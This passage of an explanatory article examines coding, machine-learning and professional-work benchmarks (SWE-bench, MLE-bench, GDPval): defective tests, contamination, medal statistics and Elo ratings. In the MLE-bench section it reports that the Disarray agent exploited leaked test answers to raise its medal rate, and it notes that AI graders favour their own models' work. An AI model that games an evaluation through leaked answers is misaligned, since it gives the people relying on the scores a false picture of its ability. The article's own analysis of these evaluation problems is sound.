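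If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is defective. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved, which would include most of those with overly lenient tests. Brand and Denain warn that a patch can pass the tests and still introduce new faults, partly because the benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed. The tasks o3 solved could also include some with overly narrow tests, if o3 had seen the human repair in training and knew which names to use.

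Models sometimes pass tasks like the 82 defective ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. A model could therefore score above 83.6%, the maximum without the defective tasks, by guessing or remembering details that the issue leaves out. If no model could pass the defective tasks, the 80.9% record would be only about 14 tasks short of the maximum, and the benchmark's defects would explain most of the apparent slowdown.

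In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that defects explain most of the failures. They found 51 tasks that none of the ten highest-scoring systems on the official leaderboard had solved. A third of these are labelled as taking over an hour, compared with 9% of the whole benchmark, which suggests that the unsolved tasks are simply harder. That inference holds only if defects are equally common in short and long tasks.

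The 2024 reviewers rejected long tasks far more often than short ones, so any defects they missed are probably also concentrated among the long tasks. The time labels alone can't show whether a task is hard or broken.

### Solutions in the training data

The tasks, repairs and related discussions are all public, and developers train models on public code. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model's training data included its answers. OpenAI first noticed this in its own model. One Django task has tests that require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

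OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 could see the answers and had up to 15 turns to draw them out. Gemini reproduced a Django fix to the rule for valid usernames, including the exact line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Claude quoted a comment word for word from the code around another fix. GPT-5 could have leaked the answers in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the most serious cases for this.

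These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many, or of how many points each model gained as a result. Its evidence therefore doesn't establish its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The Decoder also suggested a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals. But one of the three models was OpenAI's own, and the defective tests are public, so anyone can check them.

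Liu and colleagues tested for contamination by checking whether the top ten systems do better on older pull requests, and found no detectable effect. This is weak evidence against contamination, because even the newest tasks were public by October 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues published the benchmark, long before developers trained the leading models of 2025. A useful comparison would need some tasks that the models could not have seen.

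An agent can also look up an answer it hasn't memorised. A repository normally includes a record of every change, so a snapshot that keeps later changes may contain the human-written fix. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and gives the agent no network access.

### SWE-bench Pro, the proposed successor

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* uses the same grading rule, but its public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in proprietary products, and it adds a private set from start-ups. Experts also rewrote each problem statement and attached a list of requirements, sometimes including the names that the tests expect. This should prevent failures like the one over get_annotation.

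OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter checked all the public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. These percentages refer to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February.

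The best model must have passed many of the broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means about 587 successes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 successes came from broken ones. On the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests miss incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main defect in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed a few dozen with other defects, by guessing the missing requirements or remembering the solution. In February OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

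OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. SWE-bench saved effort mainly by using tests that already existed, and this approach would give up that advantage.

### Who still reports scores

When Liu and colleagues retrieved the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard on 30 July 2026, the two best systems had each solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%. The leading entries were too close to rank reliably. All the entries dated from 2023 to 2025. Neither the 79.2% nor the 80.9% that OpenAI cited in February covers models released since then.

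Anthropic has continued to publish SWE-bench results. Its report on Claude Opus 4.5 covers the Verified, Pro and multilingual versions and has a section on removing test material from the training data. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, the company stated that the model's lead over the previous version held after problems that showed signs of memorisation were excluded, but it did not publish the scores without those problems.

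Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified, using the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores improved significantly, so Epoch's new scores are not comparable with those from 2025, even for the same model. Leaving out the other 16 tasks matters less. Without them, GPT-5 Mini's score on another version of the test would change by only 0.1 points.

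Researchers also still use the benchmark to study scaffolds. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (November 2026) uses 40 of its tasks and lists their time labels. Contamination distorts the results less when two scaffolds are compared on the same model, because the model has memorized the same material in both cases.

For comparing models, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score that counts only the tasks that passed. On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the 82 tasks that OpenAI found defective would remove many of the failures that are not the model's fault. The other 418 tasks would still be public, so a model could have seen their answers.

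## MLE-bench: machine-learning competitions scored by medals

MLE-bench grades predictions rather than code, so it avoids the problem of tests that reject correct code. The agent trains a model on one set of data and uses it to predict the answers for another, and any method that predicts well gets a good score. Deciding what score counts as a success is harder. Chan and colleagues used medals, which depend on the scores of the people who originally entered each competition.

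### Choosing the competitions

Kaggle hosts contests in which companies and research groups provide a dataset and entrants compete to make the best predictions from it. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished contests. They excluded contests organised by community members, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. A contest had to have a clear description, require skills that machine-learning engineers still use and have a score that a program could compute offline. At least two engineers screened each of the 75 contests in the final set.

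Kaggle often keeps the test data private even after a contest ends. In those cases, the researchers made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%. Some of these test sets are very small. For example, a contest on finding ink in ancient scrolls had three public samples, so its new test set has only one. To check that scores remained comparable, the researchers confirmed that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard.

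They also labelled each contest by how long they thought an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They rated 22 contests Low (under 2 hours), 38 Medium (2 to 10 hours) and 15 High (more than 10 hours). A sensible solution may fall far short of a medal, so the labels don't show how long a person would need to win one. The 22 Low contests also form MLE-bench Lite, a version of the benchmark that is cheaper to run.

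### Ships and icebergs

In one of the Medium contests, set by the oil company Statoil, entrants must tell whether a satellite radar image shows a ship or an iceberg. The public training set has 1,604 images. Chan and colleagues set aside 20% of them, about 321, as the new test set and gave the agent the other 1,283 with their labels.

The contest's score is the average log loss over all images. If the agent's model gives the right answer probability p, the loss on that image is −ln(p). A model that always answers 50% scores 0.693, and a perfect one scores 0.

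In the standard set-up, the agent has 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) for training models. With AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests, the agent first writes a script that trains a classifier and estimates its log loss on held-back training images. It then repeatedly fixes errors or tries a change, keeping the best version so far, until time runs out. Finally, it submits a file with a probability for each test image. The agent can use a tool to check the file's format, but the tool gives no score. The agent may not label the images itself or look up other people's solutions.

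The grader computes the log loss and finds where that score would have ranked on the contest's final leaderboard of 3,330 teams. In contests with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% win at least bronze and the top 5% at least silver. Gold goes to the top ten plus one more place for every 500 teams.

| Medal | Places in the iceberg contest |
|---|---|
| Gold | 1 to 16 |
| Silver | 17 to 166 |
| Bronze | 167 to 333 |
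| None | 334 to 3,330 |

According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), gold required a log loss of about 0.114. Because the new test set is small, meeting this threshold is partly a matter of luck. If the model gives the right answer a probability of only 1% on one image, the loss on that image is 4.6, which raises the average over all 321 images by 0.014, or an eighth of the gold threshold. On the original test set of about 8,400 images, the same mistake would have added only 0.0005.

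A medal is also easier to win in a small contest. In contests with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% win at least bronze. A contest on detecting insults had 50 teams, so winning bronze there requires beating 30 teams, compared with almost 3,000 in the iceberg contest.

### What the medals leave out

The headline score counts all medals alike, so in the iceberg contest every place from first to 333rd earns the same credit, and every lower place earns none. An agent that improved from 3,000th place to 334th would gain nothing, but moving up one more place would earn it full credit.

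Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, prefer the percentile rank. For place R among N entries, it is:

percentile rank = 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1)

The improvement from 3,000th to 334th raises this from 10 to 90, while the step from 334th to 333rd adds only 0.03.

The choice of measure can change which agent scores higher. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their agent, AIRA2, with others on 30 of the contests, a subset from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5. With 24 hours per contest, CobraAgent won a medal (bronze or better) in 78.9% of attempts and AIRA2's best version in 72.2%. But AIRA2 had the higher average percentile rank, 81.5 against 72.7, and won gold in 41.1% of attempts against CobraAgent's 16.7%. AIRA2 also used eight GPUs to CobraAgent's one, so these results don't show that its design is better.

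Percentile ranks can mislead too, because they can exaggerate small differences in score. One tabular Lite contest had 1,152 teams and a gold threshold of 0.998, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. Chan and colleagues list it among three contests whose top and median scores hardly differ, so a negligible improvement there can move an agent up hundreds of places.

### The people behind the leaderboard

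Kaggle entrants often worked for weeks or months, many of them in teams. They could typically submit up to five times a day and see each score on a public leaderboard, whereas an agent works for a day and gets no official score until the end. Unlike METR's baselines, Kaggle's leaderboards don't record how long each team worked, so a medal can't be converted directly into hours of human work.

The agents have an advantage too, because they can use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist when people entered the older contests. In 2024, agents won medals in contests that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. Newer methods may explain this, but Chan and colleagues point out that the later contests were often harder.

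Winning a medal in every contest would be extraordinary for a person. As of October 2024, only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests, and they had years to do it.

### Medal rates since 2024

For the first MLE-bench results, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, and AIDE did best. The other two, MLAB and OpenHands, are general-purpose and tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score. Of the four models tested with AIDE, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts, about twice as many as any other model.

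| Agent | Model | Date | Time limit | Runs per contest | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | GPT-4o | October 2024 | 24 hours | 3 | 0.8% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | October 2024 | 24 hours | 3 | 4.4% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | October 2024 | 24 hours | 36 | 8.7% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 hours | 16 | 16.9% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 12 hours | At least 3 | 61.3% |
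| Disarray | Several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | February 2026 | 24 hours | At least 3 | 77.8%, using leaked answers |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini models | November 2026 | 24 hours | 1 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini models | November 2026 | 48 hours | 1 | 76.0% |

The February 2026 results come from the public leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain. The latest come from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that lists what might be limiting its performance and runs experiments to test each item. Chen and colleagues call 76.0% the highest medal rate reported on the full benchmark, which is true only if Disarray is excluded.

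The complexity labels predict medals only roughly. In 2024, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at Low contests, 8.8% at Medium and 10.0% at High. Disarray's rates were 90.9%, 72.8% and 71.1%. Both agents did much better on Low contests, but neither did clearly worse on High than on Medium. The difficulty of winning a medal depends on the other entrants as well as on the work, so medals need not be harder to win in High contests than in Medium ones.

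### Scaffold and computing budget

A better scaffold can raise scores more than a better model. *MARS* (2026) reports that the AIDE scaffold won medals in 18.4% of attempts on the Medium contests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.3% with Gemini 3 Pro, with three runs each. On the public leaderboard, the newer MLEvolve scaffold reached 57.9% on the same contests with Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model therefore added about 8 points and the newer scaffold about 32, although differences in hardware may account for some of the second gain.

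The Lite results in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) fit this pattern. The paper's agent won medals in 81.8% of attempts with both Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, which come from different developers. The more expensive GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 13.6 percentage points lower, equivalent to three of the 22 contests.

The software and hardware around a scaffold affect its score even when the scaffold is unchanged. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, rebuilt AIDE in their own environment and scored 10.7 points more on Lite than Chan's team had reported. They used an Nvidia H200, a much more powerful GPU than the A10, so the software alone can't explain the gain.

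They also found that agents choose what to submit using only their own estimates of their scores, which can be wrong. Submitting the version with the best true test score would have raised an agent's medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues later had a separate program score every version on the same held-back data, with the answers hidden from the agent. Without this, AIRA2's medal rate at 24 hours was 46.5% instead of 57.8%, and it barely rose over the next two days.

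More time and hardware help, provided that the scaffold can use them:

| Agent and model | Change in budget | Change in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 24 to 100 hours | 8.7% to 11.8% |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | One GPU to two | 8.7% to 10.2% |
| PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 to 24 hours | 52.0% to 61.3% |
| AIRA2, Gemini 3 Pro, 30 contests | One GPU to eight, for 24 hours | 41.1% to 57.8% |
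| AIRA2, Gemini 3 Pro, 30 contests | 24 to 72 hours, with eight GPUs | 57.8% to 61.1% |

The gain from a second GPU in 2024 was within the margin of error, and Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that GPT-4o had tried to use the extra GPU. AIRA2 gives each GPU to a separate worker, and the workers build on one another's solutions. When the workers ran independently, eight GPUs eventually did no better than one.

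Leaderboard entries don't have to use the recommended standard machine. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes an entry, ML-Master 2.0, that used two GPUs and prepared on 407 other Kaggle contests. This preparation is legitimate, but it means the entry's score of 56.4% measures something different from the score of an agent without it.

### Differences between runs

o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each contest and only the best counted. Best-of-several figures should therefore be kept separate from averages. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 contests, or 72%, but counts a contest if any of three runs won a medal. The average rate per run can't be higher than 72% and is probably lower.

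The leaderboard's guidelines ask for at least three independent runs, called seeds. The average of the 36 seeds for GPT-4o with AIDE had a standard error (its typical distance from the average of endless runs) of 0.5 points. This implies that single runs varied by about 3 points, and that averaging three would reduce the standard error to about 1.7.

If Pro² Agent's runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4 points. The agent gained 5.3 points, or four contests, from a second day, and that gain could easily be mostly luck. The evidence that extra time helps is stronger for AIRA2, whose scores rose in nearly every version tested.

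The standard errors printed beside the scores can also mislead, because they don't all seem to be calculated the same way. AIRA2's 72.2% has a standard error of 4.7 points and CobraAgent's 78.9% has one of 1.1, but this doesn't mean AIRA2's results vary four times as much. AIRA2's standard error matches the result of treating all 90 attempts as independent, which includes variation between contests. The leaderboard's convention is to compare only the averages of the three runs. Those averages can agree by chance, as in the Lite results of 81.8%, where the printed error is zero.

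Small subsets make the problem worse. *MLE-World* (2026) compared several agents with three runs on each of 17 contests, so a single attempt changes an agent's medal rate by about 2 percentage points. AIDE won gold in 11.8% of attempts and Fusion in 5.9%, a difference of three medals. Yet Fusion submitted valid solutions more often, and its average percentile rank was 10.4 points higher. No agent won a medal in nine of the 17 contests, so those contests could not separate the agents by medal rate.

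### Memorised solutions and leaked answers

Winning Kaggle teams often publish their methods, and a language model's training data may include them. Chan and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they measured how familiar each contest's main page and five most popular discussion posts were to the model underlying GPT-4o, by averaging the probability it gave to each successive piece of the text. GPT-4o did no better on the contests with the most familiar text.

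The researchers then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the contest names and references to Kaggle. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. This rules out a large effect from recognising the contest, but given the standard errors, a loss of about 2 points, a quarter of the score, would have been hard to detect. A model might also recognise a contest from its data. The researchers also ran a plagiarism detector on the medal-winning code and found no copying, though such a tool can't detect a borrowed strategy.

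These tests cover GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for later models. All the medal rates above 60% come from much newer models.

Leaked answers are a more definite problem. Chan and colleagues list four contests whose files reveal test answers. In one, the agent must predict whether a request for a free pizza on an online forum succeeded, and the data include the giver's username, which gives away the outcome. Disarray's developers acknowledge that their agent exploited leaks. If leaks earned it medals in all four contests and no other contests had leaks, its medal rate without them would still be about 72%. An agent could also use the username field as ordinary data without its developers noticing, so entries that don't report exploiting leaks may have benefited too.

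OpenAI plans to correct the faults in a second version of the benchmark. Until then, it is keeping the flawed competitions so that new scores remain comparable with those already on the leaderboard.

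## GDPval: professional work compared with an expert's

MLE-bench can rank an agent against thousands of people because every Kaggle contest has a numerical score. Most office work has no such score, and no program can reliably decide whether a legal memo or a sales presentation is good enough to send. In GDPval, people compare a model's work with that of a professional in their own occupation and choose the better one. This lets OpenAI test far more kinds of work than the other three benchmarks cover, but the score depends on the quality of the professional's work as well as the model's.

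### From sectors to tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, government, manufacturing and healthcare. In each sector they took up to five occupations with the highest total wages, provided that most of the work happens on a computer. To check this, they took each occupation's activities from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o classify them as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its activities were digital, weighted by their frequency, importance and relevance. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

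Professionals from these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and fewer than 10% of applicants were accepted. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. An average of five reviewers checked each task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that someone else in that occupation could do the work with the information given.

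Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the public set, so every occupation counts equally, whatever its wages. A GDPval score therefore doesn't estimate the share of GDP that a model could produce. The public tasks cover only 14% of the O\*NET activities that Patwardhan and colleagues count (208 of 1,470).

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that basing a general benchmark on shares of GDP is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay off quickly, and their own benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Choosing sectors this way is sensible for predicting revenue but would work poorly for measuring how widely models can do office work, which is closer to what GDPval's designers wanted to know.

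### One task: a plan of the stage

The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces one of the public tasks in full. The model acts as the sound technician for a five-member touring band. It has to draw a stage plot, the plan each venue uses to set up the stage before the band arrives.

The request describes what every musician needs. The two main singers hear themselves through earpieces, so the signal from each of their microphones has to be split between the earpiece and the venue's mixing desk. The drummer also sings but uses no earpiece, and needs a floor loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box.

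The deliverable is a stage plan on a one-page landscape PDF, with the front of the stage at the bottom. It must show an icon for every amplifier, microphone, loudspeaker and connection box, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. An agent might write code to draw the plan, convert the page to an image, notice that two labels overlap and move one of them.

A program could check that the file has one page and perhaps that the lists are complete, but a technician is well placed to judge whether a stage crew could work from the plan in a hurry. The written request for this task contains everything the model needs, but about two-thirds of GDPval's tasks also come with reference files, such as spreadsheets, photographs or recordings. A single task can have as many as 38.

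### Completion times

The professionals reported how long each task had taken them rather than being timed as they worked. Reviewers from the same occupation corrected times that looked wrong.

| Hours to complete | 220 public tasks | All 1,320 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A quarter take no more than | 2.4 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Three-quarters take no more than | 10 | 8 |
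| Mean | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Longest | 100 | 605 |

A few very long tasks pull the means far above the medians. The longest would take about 15 working weeks, while half of all tasks take four hours or less. Patwardhan and colleagues' cost analysis also gives a mean of 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, for the public tasks. These figures are rough, as the gap between 6.7 and 9.5 hours shows.

GDPval's experts reported their own times, which may be too high or too low. They were also working in a job they knew, unlike METR's baseliners, so a five-hour task in GDPval may involve more work than a five-hour task in METR's suite.

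### Blind comparison

A grader from the relevant occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the original experiments, each model attempted every public task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

The comparisons were not completely blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so a grader familiar with chatbots could sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model.

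Experts often disagree about the same deliverable. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict H as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders tossing coins would agree half the time. If each ignored the work and picked the professional's at random 88% of the time, which is roughly how often GPT-4o lost, they would agree 79% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to how easily experts can tell such work from a professional's, but some of it is expected by chance when graders usually prefer the professional's work.

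Averaging nine comparisons per task cancels out much of the random disagreement among graders, but it can't correct for tastes they share, such as a preference for polished slides or a dislike of text that reads like a chatbot's.

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. The comparison excludes 12 public tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, for example because they required internet access. The grader agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

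### What a 50% win rate means

A 50% win rate on GDPval, with ties counted as half a win, means parity with the expert, but it doesn't measure the share of tasks done adequately. A second professional exactly as good as the expert would score 50% whether both did every task well or both did every task badly, because graders would prefer each one's work equally often.

GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons with professionals' work, but many of the deliverables that lost were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad the losing deliverables were. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work although the professional's was stronger. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

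GPT-5 lost 61.2% of comparisons. If its work was unusable in 29% of those losses, it would have been unusable in about 18% of all comparisons and usable in about 82%, more than twice its win rate. This estimate assumes that all the work that won or tied was usable. Nobody checked this, and a model can win because the professional's work was poor.

The headline figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model at 50% with 10% ties has won 40% of its comparisons and lost 50%. With that many ties, a model that won as often as it lost would score 55%. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%, which includes ties, as the share of times it did better than an expert.

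### OpenAI's results since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, the best of the original results published in September 2025. GPT-4o, from the previous year, scored about 12%. The strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

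The models ran in different scaffolds. OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, while the researchers used Claude through Anthropic's app so that it could use the app's new file-creation feature. The difference between 47.6% and 38.8% therefore reflects the products as well as the models.

The win rate also partly reflects how the work looks. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude win rates of 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. The plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so format may not be the only reason for the difference.

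GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Over half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote general instructions telling it to convert each page to an image and look for mistakes. It then inspected its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. GPT-5 could already find these faults, so the original score understated what it could do with better instructions.

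In December 2025 OpenAI reported a much larger gain. *Introducing GPT-5.2* states that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and concludes that it outperforms professionals on well-specified tasks. That claim is probably right on GDPval's own terms, since the model lost 29.1% of comparisons and so won more often than it lost unless ties made up at least 41.8%.

OpenAI has since given the original benchmark less prominence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the model's September 2026 launch materials did not include GDPval.

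When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it reported results on GDPval v2, a second version of the benchmark that it uses internally. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2 as longer assignments drawn from projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger model, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor while producing 22% less text, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained 5.3 points.

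OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". A gain in percentage points can't show that outputs meet that standard, because a rise from 40% to 46% and a rise from 80% to 86% are both six-point gains. Outsiders also can't repeat the test while it remains internal, although they can repeat GDPval's 220 public tasks.

### From preferences to ratings

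A win rate against one professional compares each model with the same opponent. When models compete directly with one another, an analyst needs a way to combine results from many different pairings. The Bradley–Terry model does this by giving each competitor a strength, s. The probability that graders prefer competitor i's work to competitor j's is:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is the item response formula with a discrimination of 1 and an opponent's strength in place of a task's difficulty. The analyst fits it the same way, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side.

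Published ratings normally use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats model C in 75%. Each result means odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a rating gap of 191 points, so A's rating is 382 points above C's. The formula then predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). If A actually beats C only 80% of the time, perhaps because C is unusually good at the kind of work A does badly, no set of ratings will fit all three results exactly.

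Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so they stay the same if every rating rises by 100 points. The analyst therefore has to fix one competitor's rating, and ratings with different fixed points can't be compared directly.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis uses this method in GDPval-AA, its own test based on the 220 public tasks. GDPval-AA replaces the professional's deliverable and the human graders.

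| | GDPval, original experiments | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A professional | Another model |
| Judge | Experts from the occupation | One of three AI models |
| Attempts per task | Three | One |
| Scaffold | Differs between developers | The same for every model |
| Score | Share of wins and ties | Elo rating, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600 |

Every model runs in a scaffold called Stirrup, which lets it search the web, run commands and, if it can process images, view them. The model has up to 250 turns and can abandon a task as impossible. A judge then receives the request, the reference files and two anonymous submissions. The judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, but only Gemini judges tasks with audio or video. After an initial round of varied pairings, Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because a comparison with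 an obvious winner adds little information.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Under the Elo formula, a 9-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of direct comparisons. Each of these ratings has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is much clearer and corresponds to winning 82% of comparisons.

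That 82% applies to a judge that makes no mistakes. Version 2.1 uses a variant of Bradley–Terry called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges sometimes choosing the weaker submission. If a judge recognises the better work with probability q, the chance of a verdict for the stronger model is:

qP + (1 − q)(1 − P)

If q is 90%, for example, 82% becomes about 76%. Artificial Analysis reports that accounting for these errors spreads the ratings further apart but largely preserves their order.

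*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1428 points, when Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. Older ratings are on a different scale, so the 438-point difference between 1428 and 1866 doesn't measure progress.

GDPval-AA compares models with each other, so it can still separate them after they all outperform the professional. But because the comparison includes no human work, a rating of 1866 can't show whether a model is below, at or above a professional's level. The ratings also depend on AI judges sharing experts' preferences. OpenAI's own automated grader fell short of this, especially when grading OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 5 is both a judge and a competitor on the GDPval-AA leaderboard. Choosing among judges from three companies should reduce any favouritism, though it would not remove a preference that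 all three share. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index in version 5.0 and now reports it separately.

### How far GDPval tests autonomy

The agent completes each task without human help, from reading the files to producing the finished document. On the longer tasks, it does work that would take a professional days.

Before the agent starts, however, someone has already decided that the work is worth doing, collected the relevant files and described the result they want. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what is needed takes effort in real jobs. They also left out tasks that require proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The agent delivers once and gets no feedback, whereas a client might return a draft with comments or change the brief halfway through.

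To see how much the detailed requests help, the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5's win rate fell, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Yet experts rated 89% of the original requests as about as specific as they would expect at work. These findings are compatible, because a professional may well write a request this clear when delegating work but must first understand the problem.

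GDPx leaves more of this to the agent. In its finance task, models must find the facts about a company takeover in some 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The best model scored 12% overall when Kan and colleagues published the benchmark. The tasks differ from GDPval's in too many ways to attribute the low score to missing context alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from its own work.

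GDPval also leaves someone to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time a professional needs when trying the model once and redoing the task if its work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

If a professional tries the model first and does the task by hand when the model's work falls short, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its work, w its win rate and H the time to do the task by hand. On the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes, 90 times faster than a person, but with its win rate of 39% the expected time is still 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. With GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5%, the expected time is 464 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand.

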